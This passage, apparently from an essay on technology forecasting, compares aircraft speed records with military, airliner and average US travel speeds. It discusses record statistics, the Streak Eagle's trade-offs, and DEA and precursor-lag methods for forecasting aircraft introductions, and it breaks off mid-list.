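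The table's figures for earlier decades are calculated back from 1995, assuming growth of 2.7% a year, the rate Ausubel and colleagues found for American travel per person, including walking, since 1880. For 1960 the calculation is 38.7 ÷ 1.027^35 = 15.2 miles a day. The same method gives 3.1 miles a day for 1900, which agrees well with the three or four miles that Planetizen's *Our World Accelerated* gives for the time before the car. A longer report of the same name from the Victoria Transport Policy Institute estimates that people now travel about ten times faster and farther than in 1900, compared with about twelve times in the figures here.

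The estimates assume a constant growth rate, which smooths out the Depression, the war and the arrival of the motorway, so the figures for single decades are rough. They are also probably too high. Ausubel and colleagues put the average speed of an American car at only about 25 mph, and the 1995 survey implies about 34 mph for journeys to work (11.6 miles in 20.7 minutes). An average that includes walking should not be much above these, even with some air travel. If Americans spent 75 minutes a day travelling, every figure in the column would fall by a fifth, and the 1995 average would be 31 mph, but the growth rates would not change.

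All speeds in the table are in miles per hour, and "est." marks a figure worked back from 1995.

| Year | Fastest crewed aircraft flight to date | Fastest military type in squadron service | Cruising speed of a long-haul airliner | Average speed of all US travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 194 (Nieuport-Delage, 1920) | About 120 (fitted curve) | Gap | 5 est. |
| 1930 | 358 (Supermarine S.6 seaplane, 1929) | Gap | 120 (Ford Trimotor) | 7 est. |
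| 1940 | 469 (Messerschmitt Me 209, 1939) | Gap | 180 (Douglas DC-3) | 9 est. |
| 1950 | At least 891 (Bell X-1, 1947) | 671 (F-86A) | 310 (Lockheed L-049) | 12 est. |
| 1960 | About 2,100 (research aircraft before the X-15) | 1,526 (F-106) | 315 (Douglas DC-6B) | 15 est. |
| 1970 | 4,520 (X-15, 1967) | Over 2,000 (SR-71) | 545 (Boeing 707) | 20 est. |
| 1980 | 4,520 | 2,193 (SR-71) | About 545 | 26 est. |
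| 1990 | 4,520 | Under 2,193 | About 545 | 34 est. |
| 2000 | 4,520 | Under 2,193 | Gap | 37 (2001) |
| 2010 | 4,520 | Under 2,193 | Gap | 36 (2009) |
| 2020 | 4,520 | Under 2,193 | Gap | Gap |
| Source | FAI records; NASA | Hetman's curve; FAI records; SR-71 sources below | Harris; Nakicenovic | Ausubel and colleagues; Bureau of Transportation Statistics |

Cruise speeds probably changed very little during the gaps at the end of the airliner column. The Boeing 787, a common long-haul type by 2020, cruises at about Mach 0.85, or roughly 560 mph.

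### The X-15 and the SR-71

The two fastest aircraft in the table show how far apart a record and a service speed can be, even within one air force and one decade.

North American Aviation built three X-15s, which NASA and the American armed services flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. On each flight, a B-52 bomber carried the X-15 to about 45,000 feet and released it at over 500 mph. The rocket engine burned for 80 to 120 seconds, and the pilot then glided down and landed at 200 mph. The X-15 landed on a dry lakebed because it had skids instead of main wheels and its nose wheel could not steer. A normal flight lasted 8 to 12 minutes. For the record flight, engineers fitted one X-15 with external fuel tanks that added roughly a minute of thrust, and on 3 October 1967 the Air Force pilot Pete Knight reached 4,520 mph, or Mach 6.7. NASA calls the record unofficial. The X-15 was built for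 research and yielded more than 765 reports.

The SR-71 was a reconnaissance aircraft with a crew of two that took off from a runway under its own power and had a range of more than 2,900 miles. NASA's *Blackbird FAQ* (2013) lists 32 SR-71s, 29 for operations and three for training. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Lockheed SR-71A*, the aircraft entered service in January 1966 and remained the world's fastest operational aircraft until the Air Force retired it in January 1990. An SR-71 set a record of 2,193 mph on 28 July 1976. Airman Magazine's *Airframe* describes the SR-71 as still the fastest crewed jet-powered aircraft in history, so any crewed jet that squadrons have flown since must be slower.

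The SR-71 was half as fast as the X-15 but spent far more time in the air. The X-15's 199 flights lasted 8 to 12 minutes each, or 27 to 40 hours in total across all three aircraft. The SR-71 on display at the museum alone flew for 2,981 hours. Even so, the SR-71 was not ordinary aviation, and 32 aircraft would barely affect an average speed weighted by use.

### Growth before and after 1960

The yearly growth rate is (end speed ÷ start speed)^(1/number of years) − 1. For the record between 1920 and 1960, 2,100 ÷ 194 = 10.8 and 10.8^(1/40) = 1.061, or growth of 6.1% a year. The other rates use the same formula.

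| Series | Before 1960 | After 1960 | From 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest flight | 194 to 2,100 in 40 years: × 10.8, 6.1% a year | 2,100 to 4,520 in 60 years: × 2.2, 1.3% a year | Zero |
| Fastest squadron type | 120 to 1,526 in 40 years: × 12.7, 6.6% a year | 1,526 to 2,193 in 20 years: × 1.4, 1.8% a year | About zero until 1990, then a fall |
| Long-haul airliner | 120 to 315 in 30 years: × 2.6, 3.3% a year | 315 to 545 in 30 years: × 1.7, 1.8% a year | About zero |
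| Average US travel | 5.2 to 15.2 in 40 years: × 2.9, 2.7% a year (assumed) | 15.2 to 36.1 in 49 years: × 2.4, 1.8% a year | 19.9 to 36.1 in 39 years: × 1.8, 1.5% a year |

The four growth rates after 1960 look similar, but the growth came at different times. The record more than doubled by 1967 and has not changed since. Squadron speed peaked with the SR-71. Airliner speed rose once, when jets replaced piston aircraft during the 1960s, and then stayed level. Only average travel speed kept rising after 1970, and that growth seems to have stopped in the 1990s.

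Two of these results depend heavily on choices in the data. The 2.7% for average travel before 1960 is an input, so it cannot show whether travel sped up or slowed down in those years. Counting each airliner type from its first year in service gives speed growth of 4.7% a year from the Trimotor of 1926 to the 707 of 1959, and hardly any afterwards. The squadron figure is less sensitive to such choices, since starting from 140 mph instead of 120 in 1920 would only lower the early rate from 6.6% to 6.2%.

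Dividing the record by each of the other speeds shows the gaps directly. In 1970, for example, 4,520 ÷ 545 = 8.3.

| Year | Record ÷ squadron type | Record ÷ airliner | Record ÷ average US travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | Gap | 3.0 | 52 |
| 1950 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 76 |
| 1960 | 1.4 | 6.7 | 140 |
| 1970 | 2.1 | 8.3 | 230 |
| 1990 | More than 2 | 8.3 | 130 |
| 2010 | More than 2 | Gap | 130 |

Until about 1950, airliners flew at about a third of the record speed, so the record was a fair guide to the growth of airliner speed but not to its level. Within the next decade, that ratio no longer held. The gap between the record and average travel speed was widest around 1970 and has narrowed since, entirely because average travel speed rose.

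### What a forecaster of 1965 or 1970 could see

A forecaster in 1965 already had most of the evidence. According to This Day in Aviation, Robert White flew an X-15 at 4,093 mph in November 1961. That was seven and a half times the cruising speed of a 707. For the previous generation of airliners, the ratio of record speed to cruising speed had been about three.

The timing had also begun to slip. Each new airliner speed in Harris's list had come 13 to 18 years after a pilot first flew that fast:

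- Someone passed 120 mph in 1913, and the Trimotor cruised at that speed in 1926.
- Someone passed 180 mph in 1920, and the DC-3 matched it in 1936.
- Someone passed 310 mph in 1928, and the Lockheed L-049 matched it in 1946.
- A secret German rocket aircraft passed 545 mph in 1941, and the 707 matched it in 1959.

Chuck Yeager passed the speed of sound in the Bell X-1 in October 1947. On this pattern, a supersonic airliner should have entered service between 1960 and 1965, but none did. Four cases are weak evidence for a rule, and the date of the German flight was not public at the time, but the lack of a supersonic airliner by 1965 was a warning that the pattern might not hold.

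In 1965, a forecaster could still reasonably expect another jump in airliner speed. Speed had barely changed between the L-049 and the DC-6B, and had then jumped by 73% with the first jets. Governments were also paying for supersonic airliners, including Concorde.

That case was weaker by 1970. The last X-15 had flown in October 1968 and nothing had beaten its record. Boeing's newest airliner, the 747, had many more seats than earlier airliners but was barely faster. Paulisick (1972), in an American government study called *R&D Contributions to Aviation Progress*, reprinted a 1962 chart by Ralph Lenz, a forecaster with the U.S. Air Force, that compared the speeds of combat and transport aircraft, and added a separate line for subsonic transports. He concluded that transports were taking longer and longer to reach the speeds of combat aircraft. Jet engines had shortened the lag in the late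 1950s, but it had soon lengthened again. Paulisick still expected the gap to narrow, because he thought supersonic transports were about to bring another jump in speed.

### How average speed rises while top speed stands still

Average travel speed is the mean of the speeds at which people travel, weighted by the time they spend at each. Someone who walks for 40 minutes a day at 3 mph and drives for 20 minutes at 25 mph covers 2 + 8.3 = 10.3 miles in that hour. If they walk for 20 minutes and drive for 40, they cover 1 + 16.7 = 17.7 miles. Their average speed rises by about 70%, although they walk and drive no faster than before.

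Most of the growth in the average seems to have come from changes of this kind. Ausubel and colleagues found that the typical American car had covered 9,000 to 10,000 miles a year since 1935 in about an hour's use a day, so its average speed had hardly changed in sixty years, but more people had one. People once walked about 5 km a day, and by the 1990s Americans walked perhaps 1 km. In their account, people move gradually to a faster mode, which usually costs more at first, as they become richer and the system improves.

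Speeds still differed widely between modes at the end of the century. The Public Purpose's *US Public Transport Journey to Work Market Share* puts the average 1995 commute at 31 mph by private vehicle, 16.8 mph by urban rail and 15.9 mph by bus. At those speeds, a ten-mile commute takes 38 minutes by bus and 19 by car.

Air travel has an even stronger effect, because a few hours of it cover so much distance. If a person who travels an hour a day moves ten hours a year from a car at 25 mph to an airliner at 545 mph, they cover an extra 5,200 miles. Over 365 hours of travel, that raises their average speed by 14 mph. The trip to the airport reduces the gain, but the gain requires no new aircraft. This shift happened on a large scale just as airliner speed levelled off. Harris reported that air, bus and rail carried about the same share of American public passenger travel in 1955. By 1975 air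 travel was about six times bus travel, and rail had fallen well below both.

Evidence from outside the United States fits this account. British surveys recorded both distance and time, so average speed can be calculated without assuming that people travel an hour a day. People there travelled about 4,500 miles a year in the early 1970s and 7,000 by the mid-1990s, and spent about 360 hours a year travelling in both periods. Their average speed therefore rose from 12.5 to 19.4 mph, or about 1.9% a year, while the speed record and airliner speeds did not rise. Worldwide, *Long-Term Trends in Global Passenger Mobility* reports that total travel grew almost in proportion to total income over fifty years, in which population more than doubled and income per person slightly more than tripled. Distance per person must then have roughly tripled. If travel time stayed fixed, average speed also roughly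 tripled, growing a little over 2% a year.

This kind of growth ends when most people have already moved to the faster modes, and it can reverse. British travel per person stopped growing in the mid-1990s. In the American surveys, private vehicles made 89.3% of trips in 1995 and 83.4% in 2009, while walking rose from 5.5% to 10.4%, although some of that may reflect better recording of short walks. The average journey to work slowed from about 34 mph to 30 mph. The surveys track such small changes more reliably than the annual totals of passenger-miles, because the Federal Highway Administration moved some vehicles between categories in 1997 and changed its estimation method in 2011, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics.

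## Why record performance can rise while ordinary performance does not

During the 1960s the speed record rose far above the speed of airliners. Part of the explanation for such gaps is arithmetic, which would apply even if nobody had built a better machine.

### More attempts

Suppose a factory makes LEDs by a process that never changes. Their efficacy is normally distributed with an average of 150 lm/W and a standard deviation of 5 lm/W, so about two thirds of them fall between 145 and 155 lm/W. An engineer who tests ten LEDs and reports the best will typically report about 158 lm/W. The best of a hundred will typically reach about 163 lm/W, and the best of a thousand about 166 lm/W. The reported record rises as the engineer tests more LEDs, while the average LED that customers buy stays at 150 lm/W.

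Gembris, Taylor and Suter (2007), in *Evolution of Athletic Records*, used the formula behind these figures to study sport. If *F*(*x*) is the chance that one result falls below *x*, the chance that all *n* results fall below *x* is *F*(*x*)^*n*. The best result equals *x* when one of the *n* results equals *x* and the other *n* − 1 fall below it, so the expected best is the integral of *x* · *n* · *f*(*x*) · *F*(*x*)^(*n*−1), where *f* is the density of a single result. The integral has no simple formula for the normal distribution, but a computer can evaluate it for any *n*.

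If the results are independent and nothing is improving, each of the first *n* is equally likely to be the largest, so the *n*th has a 1/*n* chance of beating all its predecessors, as Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010) explain in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*. The expected number of records among *n* results is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/*n*, counting the first result as a record.

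| Independent draws | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected number of records |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.5 |

The expected number of records is the same for any continuous distribution, but their size depends on the shape of the upper tail. For a normal distribution, the expected maximum grows slowly with the number of attempts. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives an upper bound of √(2 ln *n*) standard deviations above the mean for *n* attempts, which doubles when *n* rises from 10 to 10,000. Human height shows similarly slow growth. In figures that Gembris and colleagues collected, the tallest of 193,350 German conscripts in 1996 stood 2.17 m, and the tallest person in the country, which had over 400 times as many people, stood 2.23 m.

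Franke and colleagues also studied the case where each result is a random draw plus a drift of *c* per attempt, so the average improves steadily. The chance of a record falls at first, then settles at a constant level above zero, provided the tail is not too heavy. For the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer upper tail, the chance of a record at attempt *n* is (1 − e^(−*c*))/(1 − e^(−*nc*)). With *c* = 0.1, a drift per attempt of about 8% of the standard deviation, 100 attempts yield about 12 records, compared with 5 without drift. The difference is largest late in the series, where attempts 51 to 100 yield 4.8 records on average with drift and 0.7 without.

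A forecaster can therefore tell luck from progress by counting records per attempt, but counting them per year can mislead. *Extremes and Records* (2019) gives the expected number of records in a stationary series of *n* attempts as roughly ln *n* + 0.58. If the total number of attempts doubles every year, the expected number of records rises by ln 2, or about 0.7, every year. A field that is attracting more people and money can thus keep setting records with no improvement in the typical result, although if results are normally distributed, the margin between successive records shrinks on average.

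The sports data show how to run the test properly. Gembris and colleagues took the best result in each of 22 men's events at the German championships for every year from 1973 to 1984, and calculated the mean and standard deviation for each event. They then predicted the best result of the next twelve years, assuming that nothing had changed. In the 100 metres, the yearly best averaged 10.35 seconds in both periods. The predicted fastest time for 1985 to 1996 was 10.15 seconds, and the actual one was 10.16. In the discus, the average rose from 62.23 to 65.93 metres, and the longest throw was 69.02 metres, three metres longer than predicted. The best result fell clearly outside the predicted range in only four events, and in all four the average had shifted too. In worldwide results, which draw on many more athletes, they estimated that 20 to 50% of events had truly improved.

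They also found records that were partly due to a wider spread of performances. In the German 10,000 metres, the average barely changed, but the standard deviation grew by about half, from 16 to 24 seconds, and the best time was three seconds faster than predicted. An industry that tries more unusual designs might likewise see better records and worse failures while its average stays the same.

All these tests require the ordinary results as well as the best ones. Lists of aviation records contain only the winners, so the nearest substitute is to plot the speeds of aircraft in regular use beside the records. This comparison suggests that extra attempts explain very little of the speed curve. If attempts with the aircraft of a given year varied by 5% around their average, going from 10 attempts to 1,000 would raise the best speed by about 8.5%. The record rose nearly elevenfold between 1920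 and 1960, and squadron aircraft improved at least as fast, so the whole distribution had clearly moved. Extra attempts matter more where they are easy to make and results are erratic, as in AI tests that allow repeated attempts.

### One measure at the expense of the others

*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* points out that the best on one trait is rarely the best on a second, even when the two are closely related. If two normally distributed traits have a correlation of 0.5, the best of 100 on the first is expected to be 2.51 standard deviations above average on that trait but only about 1.25 above average on the second. If the correlation is −0.5, as it may well be for speed and range in aircraft of similar size, the winner will typically be 1.25 standard deviations below average on the second trait. These gaps arise from selection alone, and designers of record aircraft also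 give up other qualities on purpose.

The F-15 fighter is a good example because one aircraft, the "Streak Eagle", set the records while air force squadrons flew the ordinary version. The Streak Eagle, a very early production F-15A, broke eight world records for time to climb between 16 January and 1 February 1975, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *McDonnell Douglas F-15 Streak Eagle*. For the last record, it climbed to 98,425 feet in 3 minutes 27.8 seconds.

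This Day in Aviation's *16 January 1975* lists the parts that McDonnell Douglas, the manufacturer, removed to achieve this: the radar, fire-control system, cannon, ammunition-handling gear, some radios and cockpit displays, one of the generators, and the actuators for the flaps and speed brakes. Even with some added instruments, the aircraft was about 1,800 pounds lighter. The ground crew also loaded only enough fuel for each flight.

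| | Production F-15A | Streak Eagle |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off weight | Up to 44,497 lb | 27,972 to 31,908 lb |
| Thrust divided by weight | 1.15 | 1.4 |
| Spare thrust in a vertical climb, as a share of weight | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| Radar and cannon | Yes | No |
| Fuel | Enough to fight 734 miles from base and return | Enough for one climb |
| Number | 384 | 1 |

The designers went to such trouble because a moderate sacrifice in everything else greatly improved the one measure that counted. An aircraft climbing vertically uses thrust equal to its weight just to hold itself up, and only the spare thrust can accelerate it. Raising the ratio of thrust to weight from 1.15 to 1.4 is a gain of 22%, but it multiplies the spare thrust per pound of weight by 2.7, before air resistance. The true contrast may be greater. Two engines rated at 23,840 pounds of thrust each would give a ratio of 1.07 for a production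 F-15A at its maximum weight and 1.5 to 1.7 for the Streak Eagle at its record weights.

Even the unmodified fighter, one of the fastest in the world, seldom used its top speed and flew mostly at about the speed of an airliner. This Day in Aviation gives the F-15A a maximum speed of 1,650 mph at 45,000 feet and a cruising speed of 578 mph, only 33 mph faster than a Boeing 707. Each engine could run at full thrust for no more than five minutes at a time, and its continuous limit was 12,410 pounds, about half of full thrust. A pilot who held 1,650 mph for all five minutes would cover 138 miles, less than a fifth of the combat radius.

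Other drawbacks do not appear in performance figures. An engine at full power burns fuel quickly, wears faster and is very loud. Each generation of fighters has also cost much more than the last. Under Augustine's Law, a half-serious extrapolation, a single tactical aircraft would take up the entire American defence budget by 2054. Johnstone (2022), in *Augustine's Law*, asks whether the outlook is so dire, and relates the trend to generational changes in how manufacturers design and build fighters. The extrapolation makes the same mistake as Stine's speed curve, but the rise in cost helps to explain why air forces could not keep buying faster aircraft.

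### Special conditions and special buyers

The Streak Eagle also had help on the ground. A device that replaced its arresting hook held it on the runway while the engines ran up to full power, and it was airborne three seconds after release. The X-15 had even more help, since a bomber carried it aloft. A company's chief test pilot planned the Streak Eagle's flight profiles solely for these records. Ordinary squadron pilots have neither the equipment nor the opportunity to fly this way.

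Some machines were built only to set records. The Messerschmitt Me 209, the record-holder of 1939, carried no guns and used an unusual steam cooling system. Messerschmitt built four, compared with more than 34,000 of its Bf 109 fighter. The racer's other designation, Me 109R, made it look as if a version of the fighter had set the record. Rolls-Royce built only nineteen of its R engines, which powered the Supermarine S.6 and its successor. The R gave just under 2,800 horsepower, and Rolls-Royce had to redesign parts of it after failures in factory testing.

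The conditions set for a record can also hold it below the speed that ordinary aircraft reach. In 1937 Howard Hughes held the landplane record at 352 mph. Engineers expected the production Spitfire fighter to reach 362 mph at 16,800 feet, but the rules required pilots to fly record attempts no higher than 245 feet, where the air is denser and the prototype Spitfire could manage only 290 mph. Supermarine modified a Spitfire for the attempt and fitted a different engine, but it was never fast enough to be competitive. Official records from these years therefore partly reflect how fast aircraft could fly near the ground.

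States usually pay for record-setting machines. According to Skytrailer's *Streak Eagle*, the project's objectives included raising morale in the U.S. Air Force, supporting recruitment and helping to establish the credibility of its forces. A world record serves these aims better than a cheaper or quieter aircraft would. A government at war or preparing for it may also accept costs that no airline could recover from its passengers. State buyers can therefore raise record performance far above what is in ordinary use, but they can also stop funding such machines suddenly, as they did after the X-15.

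This explains the 1960s better than the number of attempts does. The X-15 did not have to carry passengers or earn money, so making it faster did not bring a faster airliner any closer.

### A frontier with several dimensions

An aircraft that has gained speed by losing payload may represent no overall progress, so one remedy is to measure both. RAND researchers developed an approach of this kind, which RAND's *Performance advances in fighter aircraft* says considers trends in several performance measures at once because development imposes trade-offs among them. Forecasting by speed alone also continued, and Murthy and Staib's *Forecasting maximum speed of aeroplanes* (1984) evaluated eight rival models for it.

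With data envelopment analysis (DEA), a technique for comparing the efficiency of organisations, an analyst can draw a frontier without deciding in advance how many pounds of payload are worth one Mach number. For each aircraft *k*, the analyst looks for the weighted mix of aircraft that beats it on every measure by the largest common factor, *φ*. If aircraft *j* scores *y_rj* on measure *r*, the analyst chooses non-negative weights *λ_j* that add up to 1 and maximise *φ*, subject to Σ *λ_j* *y_rj* ≥ *φ* *y_rk* for every measure *r*. An aircraft with *φ* = 1 is on the frontier. If *φ* is 1.25, a mix of other aircraft scores at least 25% higher on every measure.

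In a made-up example, aircraft A flies at Mach 2 with 4,000 pounds of payload, and aircraft B flies at Mach 1 with 12,000 pounds. Neither beats the other on both measures, so both are on the frontier. Aircraft C flies at Mach 1.2 with 6,400 pounds. The average of A and B is Mach 1.5 with 8,000 pounds, which is 1.25 times C's figure on each measure, so C has *φ* = 1.25.

Technology forecasting using data envelopment analysis (TFDEA) adds dates to estimate how fast the frontier moves. Suppose C was on the frontier when it first flew in 1950, and that A first flew in 1954 and B in 1956. The mix of A and B that overtook C has an average date of 1955, so the frontier moved by a factor of 1.25 in five years. The annual factor is 1.25^(1/5) = 1.046, or growth of 4.6% a year. The analyst repeats this for every aircraft that was once on the frontier and averages the rates.

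To forecast, the analyst compares a future aircraft with the last known frontier. This time *φ* is below 1 if the new aircraft is better, because the old aircraft can supply only a fraction of what it offers. With an average annual growth factor *γ*, the forecast date is ln(1/*φ*)/ln *γ* years after the average date of the mix. An aircraft with *φ* = 0.5 is twice as good as the old frontier, and at 4.6% growth a year, that improvement takes about 15 years.

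### The fighter-jet test

Inman, Anderson and Harmon (2006) tried the method on American jet fighters in *Predicting U.S. Jet Fighter Aircraft Introductions from 1944 to 1982*. They took the position of an analyst at the start of 1960 who knew the first-flight dates of the 19 fighters since 1944 and the specifications of seven that the country would want over the next 22 years. To predict when each of the seven would first fly, they scored every aircraft on its maximum Mach number, average flying hours between failures, payload, and the range of its long-range missiles.

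Their comparison was a regression that the American forecaster Joseph Martino had published in 1993. It estimates the date of an aircraft's first flight from its specifications, using the weights that best fit past data. Refitted to the 19 early fighters, it puts the year of first flight at 1937.4 + 6.89 × (Mach number) + 4.03 × (hours between failures) + 0.00269 × (payload in pounds) + 0.342 × (missile range in miles). An increase of Mach 1 thus corresponds to about seven years of progress. The equation explained 94% of the variation in the early aircraft's dates.

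The table gives each forecast and, in brackets, how many years early (−) or late (+) it was.

| Aircraft | First flight | TFDEA forecast | Regression forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-4E | 1967 | 1964.0 (−3.0) | 1959.3 (−7.8) |
| F-14 | 1971 | 1977.0 (+6.0) | 1962.6 (−8.4) |
| F-5E | 1971 | 1978.0 (+7.0) | 1976.3 (+5.3) |
| F-15 | 1972 | 1974.0 (+2.0) | 1967.6 (−4.4) |
| F-16 | 1974 | 1971.8 (−2.2) | 1967.8 (−6.2) |
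| F-18 | 1978 | 1976.4 (−1.6) | 1971.8 (−6.3) |
| F-20 | 1982 | 1977.8 (−4.2) | 1975.1 (−6.9) |
| Average size of error | | 3.7 years | 6.4 years |

A mix of 1959 fighters could reach only 30% of the F-15's level on each of four measures, and the average date of that mix was 1956. The forecasts imply that the frontier was advancing by about 6.9% a year. At that rate, closing the gap would take 18 years from 1956. The predicted date is therefore 1974, two years after the F-15 flew in 1972.

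The regression dated six of the seven aircraft too early, by 4 to 8 years. It extended a straight line fitted to the rapid progress of the 1940s and 1950s, but the aircraft came more slowly. TFDEA had no consistent bias toward early dates, and it was closer on every aircraft except the F-5E.

The evidence is still thin. With seven aircraft, one or two changes can alter the result. The method also does not always give a unique answer, because several mixes can fit equally well and lead to different dates, as Inman and colleagues note for the F-14 and the F-5E. In the conference version of their study, *Improving Time to Market Forecasts* (2005), TFDEA put the F-14 at 1968 rather than 1977, and its average error over the seven aircraft was 4.4 years. The text of the 2006 article repeats the conference version's significance levels, 7% and 13.7%, but its table gives 0.85% and 1.3%, which match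 the printed forecasts.

The analyst of 1960 in this exercise knows that the seven aircraft belong to the next 22 years. Someone who ignored the specifications and guessed 1971, the middle of that period, for all seven would have missed by 3.7 years on average, the same as TFDEA. This comparison is slightly unfair to TFDEA, which does not use the 22-year limit and could have produced dates well outside it. Still, the test shows that TFDEA is better than an extrapolated regression, but not that its dates are good enough to plan by.

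### What the wider frontier leaves out

Both methods dated the F-5E years too late because they left out range. The aircraft looked advanced on the four measures that the models used, but its makers had achieved this by accepting a range of only 120 miles, the shortest of any aircraft in the study. Martino had data on seventeen characteristics, but he could use only four in his regression because he had so few aircraft and many of the characteristics rose and fell together. DEA handles overlapping measures better, but it also needs many aircraft for each measure it adds. Neither the four measures nor the seventeen characteristics included stealth, which became central to fighter design after 1982.

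DEA also does not remove record machines from the frontier. An aircraft that beats all others on one measure, such as speed, always gets *φ* = 1, because no mix of the others can match it on that measure. An X-15 in the data would sit on the frontier however little it could carry, and would raise the standard for every aircraft compared with a mix that included it. Such a mix is hypothetical, since averaging the specifications of a rocket plane and a bomber does not show that anyone could build the result. Analysts can limit the weight given to any single measure, which Inman and colleagues suggest as a way to bring in more characteristics. Otherwise they have to exclude the record machines themselves, and so decide which aircraft count as ordinary.

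The fighter analysis also leaves out cost. DEA normally compares what a unit produces with what it uses, but Inman and colleagues found nothing in the fighter data that could serve as an input. They entered 1 for every aircraft, so a cheap fighter and an expensive one with the same performance get the same score. Anderson and others had used power consumption as an input in earlier work on microprocessors. Price could be the input for aircraft, and if fighter prices kept climbing, a frontier of performance per dollar would rise much more slowly than one of performance alone.

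Even with prices included, the method would only date when a manufacturer could offer something. Lamb (2009), in *Exploring Commercial Airplane Introduction with Multiple Regression*, a student paper, met this problem with long-range airliners. Lamb narrowed seven measures, including cruising speed, to two, the range of the aircraft with a full load and the share of composite materials in its structure. A regression on 16 airliners from 1965 to 1996 then dated eight later ones with an average error of 4.6 years. Its largest error was for the Boeing 777-300, which it placed in 1985, thirteen years before an airline first flew it. According to Lamb, Boeing had not initially aimed the aircraft at very long routes, so it arrived when the market wanted it and with less range than the technology of 1998 allowed. A later published version, *Forecasting airplane technologies*, partly attributes the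 difficulty of forecasting new airliners to the number of outside factors in a manufacturer's decision. Lamb (2009) lists fares, fuel prices, recessions, loans and competition among them.

The F-20, the last aircraft in the fighter test, is a starker case. It first flew in 1982, about four years after the TFDEA forecast. Northrop built three, found that air forces preferred the F-16, and ended the programme in 1986 without delivering one to a customer. Air forces have bought more than 4,500 F-16s, but the two aircraft count equally in the test, as one first flight each.

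## Forecasting airliners from combat aircraft: the constant-lag assumption and the cost of speed

The F-20 flew well but found no buyers. Forecasting what buyers will use requires linking the best current aircraft to those in commercial service, and the simplest link is a constant lag. Combat aircraft had flown faster than airliners since the 1920s, and airliners had repeatedly reached the combat speeds of some years before. If that pattern held, a forecaster could predict the next decade's airliner speeds from the fighters and bombers already flying.

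### Shifting the combat line

Hetman called this method trend correlation, or forecasting by precursor events. A forecaster uses the performance of one technology, the precursor, to predict that of another. The forecaster plots the speeds of combat and transport aircraft on a logarithmic scale and fits a line to each. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag in years. Shifting the combat line to the right by the lag gives the forecast for transports.

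The method is attractive because the forecaster can use speeds that combat aircraft have already reached. If airliners follow twelve years behind combat aircraft, existing data cover the next twelve years of airliner speeds. Forecasting further ahead requires extrapolating the combat trend, so a short lag makes the method nearly useless for long-range planning.

The best-known example is the 1962 chart by Ralph Lenz of the U.S. Air Force. Hetman printed a version that covers 1920 to 2000 and speeds from 100 to 10,000 mph, in which the transport line extends to a supersonic airliner. Two labels near the lines read Mach 2.2 and Mach 2.7. Surviving copies are too poor to show which points they mark, but these are the design speeds of the Anglo-French Concorde and Boeing's American supersonic airliner.

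The supersonic point differs from the earlier ones, which represent transports that airlines had flown in large numbers. No supersonic airliner existed when Lenz published his chart, and Concorde had been in service for sixteen months, with two airlines, when Hetman's report came out in May 1977. The method had also spread beyond aircraft. In the 1974 study, Hawxhurst followed the aircraft chart with a precursor forecast for quantities of documents.

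### The algebra of a lag

Suppose the speed of combat aircraft, *F*, grows at a steady exponential rate *g*, and airliners reach each speed *L* years later. Airliner speed today, *U*, is then the combat speed of *L* years ago:

*U*(*t*) = *F*(*t* − *L*) = *F*(*t*) × e^(−*gL*)

Taking logarithms gives ln *U* = ln *F* − *gL*, so on a logarithmic chart the two lines are parallel, *L* years apart horizontally and *gL* apart vertically. With growth of 7% a year and a lag of 10 years, airliners fly at a constant e^(−0.7), or about 0.50, of combat speed.

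The forecast fails if the slopes differ. If airliner speed grows at a lower rate, *h*, then setting *U*(*t*) equal to *F*(*t* − *L*) again, but letting *L* vary, gives *L*(*t*) = *L*(0) + (1 − *h*/*g*)*t*. If combat speed grows at 7% a year and airliner speed at 4%, the lag lengthens by 1 − 4/7, or about 0.43 years, every year.

That formula gives the time since combat aircraft flew as fast as today's airliners. Forecasting when airliners will match today's combat speed means counting forward, and the error is worse in that direction. If airliners now fly at half of combat speed, a constant 10-year lag implies that they will match today's combat speed in 10 years, but at 4% growth a year they need 0.7/0.04 = 17.5 years. For each year that combat aircraft take to reach a higher speed, the lag before airliners match it grows by 0.75 years (*g*/*h* − 1).

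Even if the slopes are equal, a five-year error in the lag *L* moves the forecast date by five years. At 7% annual growth, it also changes the forecast speed for a given year by a factor of e^(0.35), or about 1.4.

### Measuring the lag

Hetman thought the main difficulty was measuring the lag. The precursor and the follower rarely have exactly the same performance, so there may be no combat aircraft that flew at 310 mph to compare with an airliner that did. The forecaster has to interpolate between points, which Hetman warned was "not without risk".

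The speeds given earlier for squadron aircraft and airliners illustrate this. American squadron aircraft reached about 120 mph in 1920 and 671 mph in 1950. A straight line between those points on a logarithmic chart rises by about 5.7% a year, continuously compounded, and gives an approximate date for every speed in between.

| Airliner and first year in service | Cruising speed (mph) | Squadron aircraft reach that speed | Lag in years |
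|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Trimotor, 1926 | 120 | 1920 | 6 |
| Douglas DC-3, 1936 | 180 | 1927 | 9 |
| Lockheed L-049, 1946 | 310 | 1936 | 10 |
| Boeing 707, 1959 | 545 | 1946 | 13 |

The lag doubled in 33 years, lengthening by about 0.2 years per year. The dates are rough, because the 1920 speed comes from a fitted curve and the 1950 speed was a record set by a squadron type. But Paulisick also found an increasing lag in Lenz's chart. He said this was because higher speed had become progressively more difficult and expensive for transports, and because speed mattered less to them than to combat aircraft. Both would be reasons to expect the lag to keep lengthening.

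The method still did well on the date of the first supersonic airliner. Interpolating between 671 mph in 1950 and 1,526 mph in 1960 puts squadron aircraft at Mach 2.2, about 1,450 mph, in 1959. Adding the latest lag of 13 years gives 1972 for a Mach 2.2 airliner. If the lag keeps lengthening by 0.2 years per year, the forecast is 1975. Concorde began carrying fare-paying passengers in January 1976. The 1975 forecast uses only data from 1960 and earlier, but it rests on just four lags, so a match this close must be partly luck.

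In Bright's terms this is a success at level 4, first operational use. Earlier points on the chart's transport line had implied much more than first use, because most long-haul passengers were soon flying at each new speed.

### Jet engines, swept wings and the advances that never arrived

Inventions also passed from military aircraft to airliners. Paulisick and his working group listed 51 major advances in American aviation since 1925 and dated each one's first significant event, first military use and first civil use. Some of those relevant to speed were:

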